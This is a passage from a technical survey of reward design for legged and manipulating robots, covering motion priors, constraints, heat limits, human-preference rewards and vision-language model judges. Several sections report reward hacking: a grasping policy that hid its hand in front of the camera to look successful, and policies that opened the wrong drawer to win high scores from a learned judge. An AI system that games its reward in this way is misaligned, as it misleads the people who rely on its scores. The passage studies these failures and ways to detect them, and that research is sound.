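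The choice of recordings also limits what the policy can do. When Peng and colleagues supplied only walking clips, the humanoid never ran and could not reach the higher speeds. With only running clips, it could not match the lower speeds. The task score was 0.90 with the full set of clips, 0.46 with only walking clips, and 0.63 with only running clips.

A hand-written reward stays fixed during training, so a policy can keep exploiting any flaw it finds. The discriminator trains on the policy's movements, so it can learn to recognise an exploit and give it a lower score. But this means the reward keeps changing, so the same gait can earn different returns at different stages of training, and a rising return no longer shows that the gait has improved.

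### Replacing thirteen terms with a dog

In *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) tested whether a learned style reward could replace a long hand-written one on a real robot, the four-legged A1 that Fu and colleagues had also used. They learned the reward from 4.5 seconds of recordings of a German Shepherd pacing, trotting, cantering and turning. They compared it with the 13 style terms in Rudin and colleagues' reward and with no style reward. All three policies also received a reward for following speed commands.

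The measure of efficiency was the cost of transport, which is mechanical power divided by the product of weight and speed. A lower value means the robot uses less energy to cover the same distance.

| Style reward | Speed when told 0.8 m/s | Cost of transport | Speed when told 1.6 m/s | Cost of transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the dog | 0.77 | 0.93 | 1.52 | 1.12 |
| 13 hand-written terms | 0.88 | 1.37 | 1.67 | 1.41 |
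| None | 0.82 | 8.00 | 1.61 | 5.18 |

The policy trained with no style reward followed the commands accurately, but it did so by vibrating its legs at high speed, which was too violent to try on the real robot. The policies trained with the learned reward and with the hand-written terms were similarly accurate, but the one with the learned reward used 21% to 32% less energy at the four speeds tested. On the physical robot, the policy changed from a pace to a canter when the commanded speed rose from 1 to 2 metres per second.

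This is good evidence that a few seconds of recorded motion can replace a dozen penalties. But the comparison used a four-legged robot and only one hand-written reward, and the efficiency figures come from simulation. Escontrela and colleagues suggest that the robot saves energy because it imitates a dog, whose gait evolved to be efficient. Recordings of a less efficient animal might therefore save less. Engineers still have to choose the recordings, the discriminator's inputs and the weight of the style reward, which was 0.65 here.

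### How adversarial priors fail

A policy can earn a high reward from the discriminator with movement the engineers did not want. When Peng and colleagues trained the AMP humanoid to copy a front flip, it shuffled forwards to avoid falling. In another test, they left joint speeds out of the discriminator's inputs, and the humanoid held a fixed pose on the ground instead of rolling. Training with a tracking reward can prevent such shortcuts by ending the episode when the character strays too far from the recording. That does not work directly with AMP, which does not match each step to a particular moment of the recording.

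After adjusting for differences in timing, Peng and colleagues found that tracking also had a smaller average error than AMP on 18 of 20 single clips. For running, the joints were 2.8 centimetres out of place with tracking and 7.5 with AMP.

The best-known failure is mode collapse, in which a policy that trains on many recordings imitates only a few of them. In theory, the discriminator discourages this. If we ignore the term that smooths its output, the best possible discriminator gives a movement the score

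$$D^* = \frac{p_{\text{rec}} - p_{\text{pol}}}{p_{\text{rec}} + p_{\text{pol}}},$$

where $p_{\text{rec}}$ and $p_{\text{pol}}$ are how often the movement occurs in the recordings and in the policy's behaviour. Suppose that half of the recordings show walking and half show running, but the policy only walks. Walking then scores −1/3 and earns a style reward of 0.56, while running would score 1 and earn the full reward. The policy never collects that reward because it never runs, and its first clumsy attempts to run would look like neither gait. Collapse is therefore probably a failure of learning, although a task reward that favours one gait can add to it.

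A prior can also restrict a policy's movements. Wu and colleagues used recorded human movement for walking, goose-stepping and stair climbing, but not for running or jumping. A fast run may need larger joint movements than the recordings contain, and the discriminator would then penalise the robot for making them. They report that the prior speeds up learning and improves accuracy in the walking gaits, but makes running and jumping less expansive. All five gaits ran on the physical robot. Wu and colleagues kept their long list of hand-written reward terms and used the discriminator to supplement them.

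In *T-GMP*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a similar conflict on uneven ground. People walk differently on stairs than on a flat floor, but an ordinary discriminator receives no information about the terrain, so it may penalise a robot for adapting. Guo and colleagues recorded people on each type of terrain and gave the discriminator a map of the ground heights around the robot. They also trained a network to generate suitable example movements from the same map. They compared how often policies crossed each terrain, apparently in simulation.

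| Training method | Narrow beam | Stairs, going down |
|---|---|---|
| No recorded motion | 80% | 86% |
| Ordinary adversarial prior | 87% | 83% |
| Prior that depends on the terrain | 97% | 94% |
| The same, without a penalty for bad footholds | 94% | 86% |

The ordinary prior did slightly worse than no prior going down stairs. The terrain-dependent prior did better on both terrains, but removing a hand-written penalty for hitting or sliding off step edges eliminated most of its advantage on the stairs. The researchers also ran the policy on a full-size humanoid over eight kinds of terrain.

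### Tracking on real humanoids

Tracking a recording has worked best for acrobatic movements. In *BeyondMimic*, Liao, Truong and colleagues (2025) trained the Unitree G1 to follow recordings of about three minutes each, with the same settings for every motion. Their reward has four bell-shaped terms, for the positions, orientations, speeds and rotation rates of selected body parts, and only three penalties. The penalties discourage joints near their limits, jerky commands and collisions between the robot's own limbs.

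A real robot always drifts from the recorded path. If it is 30 centimetres to one side, a reward for absolute position would penalize every body part for being 30 centimetres out of place, even when the pose is perfect. Liao and colleagues therefore move the recording sideways and turn it to match the robot's torso before comparing the other body parts. They keep the recorded height, so the robot still has to jump as high as the person did.

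They also refined DeepMimic's random starts by dividing each recording into one-second pieces and starting more episodes in the pieces where the robot tended to fail. Without this change, policies for three long recordings still failed at a cartwheel, a spinning jump and a balance after 30,000 rounds of training. With it, they completed the recordings after 8,000 to 10,000 rounds.

In a second simulator, the robot completed all 25 recordings that Liao and colleagues tried. Because their test area was small, they tested 29 difficult excerpts on the physical robot, a G1. It performed two consecutive cartwheels, sprints, and full-turn jumps. It also performed a footballer's goal celebration from the ASAP project five times in a row, without the motion-specific correction that ASAP uses. The team chose the excerpts and does not give a failure rate, but it mentions occasional failures when the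 robot lost track of its own position, for example while getting up.

A general motion tracker is a single policy trained to follow many different recordings. Liao and colleagues, assessing systems that compete with their own, judged that earlier trackers gave up some performance for this generality. They say that TWIST worked mainly on static poses and CLONE and UniTracker mainly on slow walking, while GMT managed some fast movements but did not keep to the recorded path. *Heracles* (2026) aims to combine precise tracking with generated movement. *RedirectMimic* (2026) cites two further trackers from that year: OmniTrack, which uses physically consistent references, and PGMT, which adds perception.

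Tracking only reproduces recordings, and most tasks need more. Liao and colleagues used the behaviour of their tracking policies for walking to train a diffusion model, which generates predictions by removing noise step by step. While the robot moves, engineers can steer the predictions with a simple penalty, such as the squared difference between the predicted speed and the speed a joystick commands, without retraining for each new goal. In 50 runs of each test, the robot survived every walk with random pushes and followed a sequence of joystick commands 80% of the time. When the robot was represented in the model by joint angles instead of body positions, these rates fell to 72% and 0%.

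In situations the diffusion model had not trained on, such as after a fall or when stuck against its supporting frame, the robot mostly stayed still, and people could safely set it upright again. Liao and colleagues say that policies trained directly by reinforcement learning tend to behave erratically in such situations.

### Fitting a human movement to a robot's body

A robot's limbs differ from a person's in length, weight and range of movement, so engineers convert each recording into joint angles and positions for the robot, a step called retargeting. The converted motion is often physically impossible in small ways. For example, a person with legs 0.9 metres long walks at 1.2 metres per second, and an engineer copies the joint angles and pelvis speed to a robot with legs 0.6 metres long. The same swing of the shorter leg carries the pelvis forward at only 0.8 metres per second, so the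 planted foot has to slide at 0.4 metres per second to match the copied speed. If the engineer also copies the pelvis height, the feet hang 30 centimetres above the floor.

Retargeting programs reduce these errors but do not eliminate them. Guo and colleagues found floating feet and excessive body tilt in their converted recordings, so they trained a separate policy in simulation on each terrain to imitate the recordings. They then used the movements of these policies as the examples for the final policy. This removed the impossible parts because a simulated robot cannot float, but it required another round of training.

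Imitation can succeed even after crude retargeting. In DeepMimic, Peng and colleagues copied joint rotations unchanged from a 45-kilogram humanoid to a simulated Atlas that weighed almost four times as much. New policies for the Atlas walked as accurately as the humanoid and could also run, backflip and spin-kick, though with lower returns. However, the researchers made the copying easier by replacing groups of Atlas's single-axis joints with ball joints, and they tested the policies only in simulation.

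A recording also contains no forces. It shows where the foot goes but not how hard it presses, or whether the robot's motors can sustain the motion for ten minutes. This is one reason Liao and colleagues still need penalties for jerky commands and for joints near their limits.

### A reference that no reward could rescue

An impossible reference can prevent a robot from learning the skill at all. The reference for Bora's simulated humanoid, which failed to stand on one leg, was written by hand instead of recorded from a person. Every joint stayed within its limits, but the lifted pose put the robot's centre of mass 0.21 metres to the side of the supporting foot, so a robot holding that pose would fall over.

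Bora tried seven changes to the reward, the starting state and the exploration. Each improved the quantity it targeted, but none produced a policy that stood on one leg. The reward favoured the movement closest to the recording that the robot could make without falling, which was to keep both feet on the ground. Changing the weights changes which of the robot's possible movements counts as closest, but it cannot make the robot able to perform the recorded one.

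This kind of fault is easy to find before training, because in a pose the robot has to hold, the centre of mass must lie above the supporting foot. The check does not apply to fast movements, since a runner's centre of mass is often outside the foot. To repair the reference, Bora tilted the supporting leg sideways and turned its ankle by the same angle the other way to keep the sole flat. Each degree moved the centre of mass by about 0.95 centimetres, so a shift of 21 centimetres needed about 22 degrees. Bora used 20 degrees, within the joint's limit of 27, which left the centre of mass 2 centimetres short.

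Repairing the reference was still not enough for a policy that had to discover the tilt from the reward. It tilted the leg by 1 to 3 degrees instead of 20. Bora therefore added the reference directly to the joint commands:

$$q_{\text{target}} = q_0 + 0.5\,a + r(t)$$

Here $q_0$ is the standing pose, $a$ is the policy's output and $r(t)$ is the change in joint angles that the reference specifies at time $t$. If the policy outputs zero, the robot plays the reference, so the policy only has to learn corrections. When Bora played the repaired reference without corrections, the foot stayed off the ground for the whole movement.

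Bora does not report how well a trained policy performs the lift with this addition. The seven failed changes were all tried with the impossible reference, so they do not show whether starting episodes in mid-lift, as DeepMimic did with its backflip, would have helped with the repaired reference.

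## Constraints in place of penalties

Even policies that imitate recorded motion usually need a few penalties, but enough reward from another term can outweigh a penalty. A constraint instead limits a quantity, and the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest return among those that stay within the limit.

### When breaking a limit pays

Suppose engineers want a knee motor to stay at or below 100 newton-metres, although it can briefly produce more. They give the robot 2 points a step for each metre per second of forward speed and subtract 0.05 points for each newton-metre above the limit. A policy that exceeds the limit by 20 newton-metres loses 1 point a step, so it earns more by breaking the limit if this makes the robot over 0.5 metres per second faster. With a speed weight $k$, a penalty weight $w$ and an excess torque $\Delta\tau$, breaking the limit pays when the gain in speed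 satisfies

$$\Delta v > \frac{w\,\Delta\tau}{k}.$$

| Speed weight | Penalty weight | Speed gain that makes an excess of 20 Nm pay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.1 m/s |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.5 m/s |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.25 m/s |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 m/s |

With a linear penalty on torque above the motor's limit, a policy gains reward by exceeding the limit whenever each extra newton-metre adds more speed than some threshold. Doubling the speed weight halves that threshold, although the engineers' judgment of what the motor can tolerate has not changed. A squared penalty, $0.001\,(\Delta\tau)^2$ for a torque $\Delta\tau$ above the limit, is weaker near the limit because its slope is zero there. If the speed weight is 2 and each extra newton-metre adds 0.01 metres per second, the best policy under this penalty exceeds the limit by 10 newton-metres.

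Published rewards allow similar trades. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control for an Inline Skating Humanoid Robot* (2026) subtracts 4 points for each joint beyond its range and gives up to 5 for matching the commanded forward speed. The robot therefore gains reward by pushing one joint out of range if doing so adds more than 4 points to the speed term. The penalty is the same whether the joint is one degree or twenty degrees beyond its range.

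Engineers can prevent some violations in the simulator, for instance by capping a simulated motor's torque at 100 newton-metres. *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) points out that this works for torque but not for the force between foot and ground, so the training method has to limit that force.

### Eleven limits and three weights

Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, trained walking policies for six four-legged robots and a simulated Atlas, with masses from 11 to 135 kilograms. They solve the problem

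$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_k}(\pi) \le d_k \;\text{ for every } k,$$

where $J$ is the expected return, $J_{C_k}$ is the discounted sum of a cost $C_k$, and $d_k$ is its limit. Some costs are physical quantities, such as the sliding speed of a planted foot. Others count unwanted events, so their limits are probabilities. For joint angles, speeds and torques, the cost is the share of joints outside the allowed range, and its average may not exceed 0.025.

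The training algorithm adds a logarithmic barrier for each constraint to the return:

$$J(\pi) + \frac{1}{t}\sum_k \log\big(d_k - J_{C_k}(\pi)\big)$$

As a cost approaches its limit, the logarithm falls steeply, which pushes the policy away from the limit. With $t = 100$, the total falls by 0.01 per unit of cost when the cost is 1 below its limit, and by 1 per unit when it is 0.01 below. The logarithm is undefined beyond the limit, where an untrained policy usually starts, so Kim and colleagues temporarily raise each limit to just above the current cost, then lower it to the intended value as the policy improves.

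Their reward has three terms, for following commands, low torque and smooth actions, while the reward-only version they compared it with had twelve. Only the torque weight needed adjusting between robots. The eleven constraints still need limits, and the engineers changed some of them to suit each robot's size. But a physical limit, such as a foot clearance of 7 centimetres, is easier to choose than a reward weight, and the limits on joint speed and torque come from the robot's description file.

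Kim and colleagues tuned a constrained version and a reward-only version for their robot Raibo, then applied the same settings to ANYmal C, which is twice as heavy. The constrained policy followed commands about as well as it had on Raibo, while the reward-only policy did much worse. The reward-only policy had been more accurate on Raibo, with an error of 0.359 against 0.498. Kim and colleagues reduced the constrained version's error to 0.367 by replacing its squared velocity reward with a bell-shaped one and retuning its weights.

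In a small demonstration, engineers fixed a robot's gait once with rewards alone and once with constraints. The reward-only version took nine rounds of training. The engineers raised the weight on body contact from 1 to 100 and then to 10,000. A weight of 10,000 on foot slip then cut the speed reward from 0.96 to 0.78, so they lowered that weight to 1,000. With constraints, they needed three rounds, one for each limit. The reward-only version would have taken fewer rounds with better starting weights.

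During about 25 minutes of outdoor walking, Raibo's average costs were 0.007 for joint angle, 0.001 for joint speed and 0.002 for torque, all well below the limit of 0.025. However, these costs are averaged over the joints, so on a robot with twelve joints, one joint could be out of range 30% of the time without the average exceeding the limit.

### Violations that cut off future reward

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, use a simpler method, whose name stands for "constraints as terminations". *CaT* treats breaking any limit like a fall, except that a violation removes only part of the future reward and the simulated robot carries on without a reset. The share removed at each step is

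$$\delta = \max_i\; p_i^{\max}\,\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}},\,0,\,1\right).$$

Here $c_i^+$ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit $i$, $c_i^{\max}$ is a running average of the largest recent violations, and $p_i^{\max}$ sets the largest share of the reward that a violation can remove. Clipping keeps the ratio between 0 and 1. The algorithm multiplies the current reward and all later ones by $1 - \delta$.

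If the torque limit is 3 newton-metres, the robot applies 3.5, the largest recent excess is 1 and $p^{\max}$ is 0.25, then $\delta$ is 0.125. If the robot earns a reward of 1 per step and exceeds the limit by this amount on every step, its return with a discount factor of 0.99 falls from 100 to about 6.5. Constantly exceeding the limit would increase the return only if it multiplied the reward per step by more than 15. Doubling every reward weight does not change that factor, because the loss is proportional to the return.

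The limit is still not absolute. A single violation of this size reduces the remaining return by an eighth, so exceeding the limit once to avoid a fall gives a higher return than falling. The method also needs non-negative rewards, because otherwise breaking a limit could increase the return for the same reason that falling can.

Chane-Sane and colleagues tested the method on Solo-12, a light four-legged robot whose motor torque should not exceed 3 newton-metres. The reward covered only the speed and turning commands, and more than 60 constraint terms covered safety and style. The researchers sorted the constraints into two groups instead of choosing a weight for each term. They set $p^{\max}$ to 1 for body and knee collisions and hard footfalls, and raised it from 0.05 to 0.25 during training for the rest. When they set it to 1 for every constraint, the robot learned nothing, probably because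 an untrained robot always breaks some limit.

On flat ground in simulation, at least one joint exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time, compared with 8% for another method that adds a penalty once a cost passes its limit. That method also earned less reward. The researchers then ran two versions on the real robot, one that rewarded following commands and one that treated the commands as constraints too. They tested each of four trained policies ten times on each obstacle.

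| Obstacle | Success, with commands as reward | Time above torque limit | Success, with commands as constraints | Time above torque limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs, from the front | 100% | 0.08% | 97.5% | 0.5% |
| Stairs, sideways | 42.5% | 0.3% | 85% | 1.8% |
| Slope | 97.5% | 0.3% | 95% | 1.2% |
| Platform as high as the robot's body | 77.5% | 1.1% | 85% | 3.4% |

When the robot was rewarded for following commands, it often would not climb the stairs sideways, so it stayed within its limits but failed the task. Treating the commands as constraints instead doubled its success rate on that task but raised the violation rate sixfold. Engineers still have to decide how much safety to give up for performance.

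### Is a constraint only a penalty with the right weight?

A standard method for solving constrained problems suggests that it is. The method combines the return and the constraints into one expression, called the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \sum_i \lambda_i\,\big(J_{C_i}(\pi) - b_i\big)$$

Each $\lambda_i \ge 0$ is a multiplier and $b_i$ is the limit on cost $i$. If the multipliers are fixed, the terms $\lambda_i b_i$ are constants and do not affect which policy is best. Maximising $L$ is then the same as training on an ordinary reward with weighted penalties, $r - \sum_i \lambda_i c_i$, where $c_i$ is cost $i$ at each step.

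In the torque example, suppose the robot can choose between a gait that stays within the limit and one that exceeds it by 20 newton-metres but is 0.7 metres per second faster. The faster gait earns 1.4 more points a step, so any penalty weight above 0.07 makes the policy stay within the limit, and an engineer who knew that threshold would not need a constraint.

The reply is that nobody knows the number in advance, and it changes with the speed weight, the robot and the terrain. A constrained method finds it during training. The usual rule raises a multiplier while the cost is above its limit and lowers it while the cost is below:

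$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_i + \eta\,(J_{C_i} - b_i)\big)$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of each adjustment. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) similarly writes a constrained problem as a reward with weighted penalties and adapts the weights during training.

A fixed weight also cannot always express the limit. If the engineers allow the faster gait on 2.5% of steps, the policy will always use it when the weight is below 0.07 and never use it when the weight is above 0.07. At exactly 0.07, every mixture of the two gaits earns the same reward. The problem is less severe on real robots, which have many gaits in between.

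The reply also has experimental support. When Kim and colleagues doubled the weight on torque or smoothness, the policy responded to the new weight and still met every constraint.

In *ECO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the Lagrangian method to a real humanoid, the child-sized BRUCE. They limited its energy use and added a constraint to keep its walk symmetric. BRUCE used about 2.3 times less energy than it did with a policy trained by ordinary PPO, and about 6 times less than with model predictive control. The Lagrangian method gave the lowest energy use of the four constrained algorithms tested on BRUCE, although Kim and Chane-Sane and their colleagues had avoided it because it can be unstable. Huang's team still had to tune the energy limit, which they did in steps. They warn that combining an energy limit with many other constraints can restrict a humanoid too much, because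 it has a smaller range of workable gaits than a four-legged robot.

*Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues, 2026) adapts *CaT* to the Unitree G1. It sets separate limits for the arms and the legs, such as 4 newton-metres of torque for the arms and 20 for the legs, and starts to remove future reward at 70% of a limit. In simulation, the average change in the arms' commands was 0.65, compared with 1.72 for a policy with smoothness rewards and 1.63 for the original *CaT*. The same limits worked on five kinds of real terrain. The limits have physical units, but choosing them still took judgement. The researchers recorded how an existing policy moved and then tightened the range for the arms.

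### Heat and noise

Simulators often leave out motor temperature, although overheating has stopped several of the robots described earlier. Learning to avoid overheating is difficult because heat builds up slowly. With 50 decisions a second and a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty 40 seconds away counts for about two billionths as much as an immediate one.

Müller, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *Olaf*, dealt with this in an 89-centimetre robot of Disney's snowman. Its heavy head sits on a slim neck with small motors under a costume, and the neck often overheated in early tests. They modelled the temperature $T$ of each neck motor as

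$$\dot T = -0.038\,(T - 43.9) + 0.377\,\tau^2,$$

where $\tau$ is the torque and $\dot T$ is the rate of change in temperature. They fitted the numbers to 20 minutes of recordings, and the model's average error over a separate ten-minute run was 1.9 °C. The reward then penalises the robot whenever

$$\dot T > 0.312\,(80 - T).$$

The constraint lets the motor warm by at most 3.1 °C per second at 70 °C, 0.6 °C per second at 78 °C, and not at all at 80 °C. The temperature limit therefore restricts how fast the motor can heat up before it reaches 80 °C. According to the model, the neck can hold a torque of about 1.9 newton-metres indefinitely at that temperature.

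Without this term, the motor that tilts the neck reached 100 °C within 40 seconds while Olaf looked upwards, and the team stopped the test. With it, the motor averaged 77.3 °C in the last minute of an hour-long run. The policy held the head closer to horizontal as the motor warmed, which made it somewhat less accurate. Although the term includes a limit, it is an ordinary penalty with a weight of 2, so the result also shows that a well-designed penalty can keep a robot within a limit.

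The simulator produces no sound, so the researchers used another proxy to reduce noise. They penalised sudden changes in each foot's vertical speed, and capped the penalty because the simulator can produce very large changes at contact. On the real robot, the penalty reduced the average sound level over five minutes by 13.5 decibels, about a 22-fold reduction in sound power. It also smoothed out a small dip in the foot's path that the animators had included.

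Heat limits can make a robot move too conservatively. *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (2026) kept a four-legged robot's motors below their temperature threshold while it carried a 3-kilogram load, but the robot used conservative postures even when the motors were cool, which hindered it on steep slopes and stairs. *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance* (2026) addresses this with a second policy that adjusts the first policy's commands according to motor temperature.

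In *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) gave the policy no temperature readings. Their reward trains the policy to lower the highest temperatures at which the motors would settle if the robot kept moving the same way. In Olaf's model, for comparison, a motor under a steady torque of 3 newton-metres would settle at about 133 °C, and the policy can change this predicted temperature within a single stride. A Unitree Go2 carrying 5 kilograms at 1 metre per second walked for 174 minutes, until its battery ran out. With a learned policy trained without the heat reward, it overheated after 19 minutes.

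### What nobody thought to limit

A constraint restricts only the quantity it applies to, so a limit on joint range would not have corrected the twisted waist of Bora's robot. Within the limits, the reward alone determines which gait is best, so a faulty reward can still give a bad gait the highest score.

Engineers often learn what to limit by watching a robot fail. Müller and colleagues' heat term covers only the neck, because the motors had overheated there, so an overheating leg motor would need its own term. In Kim and colleagues' demonstration, each of the three constraints was meant to fix a fault that the team had already seen in the first policy. Constraints reduced the number of training runs needed to fix those faults, but the team still had to find the faults first.

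## Rewards learned from human judgement

Engineers cannot set limits on faults they have not thought of, but they often recognise such faults as soon as they watch the robot. Recorded motion helps only if somebody can perform the movement, and nobody can demonstrate a backflip for a one-legged robot. People can still compare the robot's attempts, and an algorithm can fit a reward function to their choices.

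### Fitting a reward to choices

In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained policies on a reward learned from human judgement in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Three processes ran at the same time. The policy practised in simulation to maximise a reward, $\hat r$, predicted by a neural network. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of the policy's behaviour and chose the better clip, called the two equal or skipped the pair. The network was trained to fit the choices collected so far.

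Let $R_A$ and $R_B$ be the sums of the predicted reward over clips A and B. The model's probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}}.$$

If the totals for A and B are 3 and 2, the formula gives a 73% chance that a person chooses A. If people choose A nine times out of ten, training widens the gap between the totals towards 2.2, where the formula gives 90%.

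The reward network is trained to minimise $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability it gives to the person's choice, so a careless answer can badly distort training. If the person picks a clip whose total predicted reward is 10 points lower, that answer adds about 10 to the loss. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. This keeps the probability of any answer from falling below 5%, so one answer can add at most about 3 to the loss.

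The predicted preference between two clips depends only on the difference between their total rewards. Adding the same constant to the reward at every step doesn't change the prediction for clips of equal length, so human choices can't determine that constant, and Christiano and colleagues normalized the rewards to average zero. The constant matters if a fall ends the episode, because it acts like an alive bonus and can affect whether the robot gets more total reward by falling or by staying upright.

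Christiano and colleagues asked people for comparisons rather than scores because the comparisons were more consistent. They also trained several reward networks and showed people the pairs on which the networks disagreed most, but in some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

### The hopper's backflip

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" first tested its method on eight simulated robot tasks with known rewards, which were hidden from the learner. With 700 human comparisons of short video clips, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. On a four-legged robot called Ant, human answers worked better than answers computed from the true reward, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

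Christiano and colleagues trained the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do a backflip, a task that had no existing reward. They judged 900 pairs of clips of the robot in less than an hour, and it learned to flip backwards, land upright and repeat. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the policy meanwhile collected about 70 hours of simulated practice, so the people saw only about 1% of it.

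For comparison, the researchers spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand. Their formula multiplied the speed of the backward roll by a factor that grew with height. It also produced a backflip, but the researchers themselves judged it much less elegant, and their judgement covers only this one movement.

The feedback has to continue while the policy learns. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start, the reward network sometimes led to strange behaviour. In the video game Pong, one agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. The early clips presumably contained no such rallies, so the human judges had no chance to reject them.

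### A hand in front of the camera

The same project produced a failure that a written reward formula would not have caused. People judged clips of a simulated robot trying to grasp an object, all seen from one camera. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

Here the reward network could predict people's choices perfectly and still reward the wrong behaviour, because the people themselves chose wrongly. The policy exploited their viewpoint, which gave them little sense of depth, whereas the arm that flipped its Lego brick had exploited an error in the code. OpenAI dealt with the depth problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people estimate depth, and didn't change the learning algorithm.

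### Judging success on a physical robot

A simulator can check whether a drawer is open by reading the drawer's position. A physical robot usually has only cameras and joint sensors, so engineers need another way to decide whether an attempt succeeded. A person can label every attempt, but then someone has to stay beside the robot throughout training.

A success classifier automates the job. Engineers collect images of success and failure and train a network to estimate the probability $p$ that an image shows success. *SERL* (2024), a software package for training physical robots, then uses the reward

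$$r = \log p.$$

An image with a success probability of 0.99 earns about −0.01, and one with a probability of 0.01 earns −4.6. The policy can earn the higher reward by finding a position that the network rates as a likely success but that differs from anything in the network's training images.

One remedy, VICE, adds every state the policy visits to the classifier's failure examples and retrains the classifier after each round. The classifier resembles the discriminator in AMP and has a similar side effect. Once the policy succeeds reliably, its successes also become failure examples, so even a perfect attempt scores only about 0.5.

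*End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) argues that fully preventing a policy from exploiting a learned reward would require failure examples covering every possible state. Its method instead has a person label a modest number of states during training.

Wrong labels can also do harm when no policy is optimising against them. Many robots learn by imitating large collections of recorded attempts, often labelled by an automatic check. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) studies simulated attempts that pass such a check although the task failed. The simulated joint sensors could distinguish some of these from real successes, but only by speed differences of about one part in a thousand, which are too small for a real robot's sensors to detect.

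### Vision-language models as judges

Unlike a classifier, which works for one task, a vision-language reward model can in principle judge any task from a video and a written instruction. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained such models to score the end of an attempt from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). Most recorded robot data show successes, so they made failures from the same videos by pairing them with instructions the robot had not followed or by cutting them short. Without these failures, the average error of their smaller model rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points.

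In a test of 22 models on 2,831 attempts with scores that people had checked, RoboReward 8B had the lowest average error, at 0.67 points, narrowly ahead of the general-purpose GPT-5 mini at 0.69. Average error treats overestimates and underestimates equally, but a policy can exploit only overestimates.

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues then used the scores to train a real robot arm on two tasks and ran 20 trials of each resulting policy.

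| Source of the reward | Toy monkey moved onto a towel | Drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Human labels | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward came closest to the human labels, although with 20 trials the gap between 80% and 90% is only two trials. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model trained for robotics, had an average error of 0.91 points and helped much less.

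### The wrong drawer

A policy can still be exploiting the judge while its success rate rises. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a robot arm that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Its main judge was Robometer, a reward model trained on more than a million recordings to estimate progress and to choose the better of two attempts (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026). The comparisons used to train Robometer need no human labelling, because the training code pairs successes with failures, with attempts at other tasks, and with videos that run partly backwards.

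Luo and colleagues trained policies in simulation and ran them on a physical arm, with 120 trials for each row below.

| Reward during further training | Opened the right drawer | Failed and opened the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's measure of task completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer, with the other drawers put back in the images | 18.3% | 10.8% |

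Robometer's reward increased successes but nearly tripled wrong-drawer failures. Similarly, in simulation, RoboReward 8B raised success by 5.9 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 11.6. Robometer's published training recipe ends an episode when the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. On simulated drawer attempts, 89% of wrong-drawer failures exceeded this threshold, compared with only 73% of real successes.

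Luo and colleagues explain the effect with a standard result about training that penalises a policy for moving far from its starting point. The best policy then makes each attempt $\tau$ more or less likely according to its reward:

$$p_{\text{new}}(\tau) \propto p_{\text{old}}(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

Here $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all attempts. For the starting policy's attempts in simulation, Robometer's average reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 overall. Training therefore replaced attempts that achieved little with both successes and wrong-drawer failures.

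The usual accuracy check did not reveal this because most failures were easy to recognise. A randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but higher than a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time. Liang and colleagues had trained Robometer to assign no progress to attempts at a different task, but that evidently did not teach it to tell drawers apart. Luo and colleagues recommend training on failures in which the robot performs the right action on the wrong object in the same scene.

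Their explanation also gives engineers a test to run before training, in which they label a few hundred attempts by the starting policy and check whether any kind of failure scores above the attempts it could replace. The test predicted the outcome in all nine studies, and Luo and colleagues made seven of the predictions before training. The studies covered only two tasks, opening a drawer and stacking a cube. The repair in the last row of the table resets the other drawers in simulation and scores the new images, so it does not work for training on a physical robot.

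*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a policy trained on a simulated assembly task using only a vision-language model's rewards. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task because the model often marked it as successful too early. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that paraphrasing the instruction can change the score such a model gives the same attempt.

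### Preferences about gait

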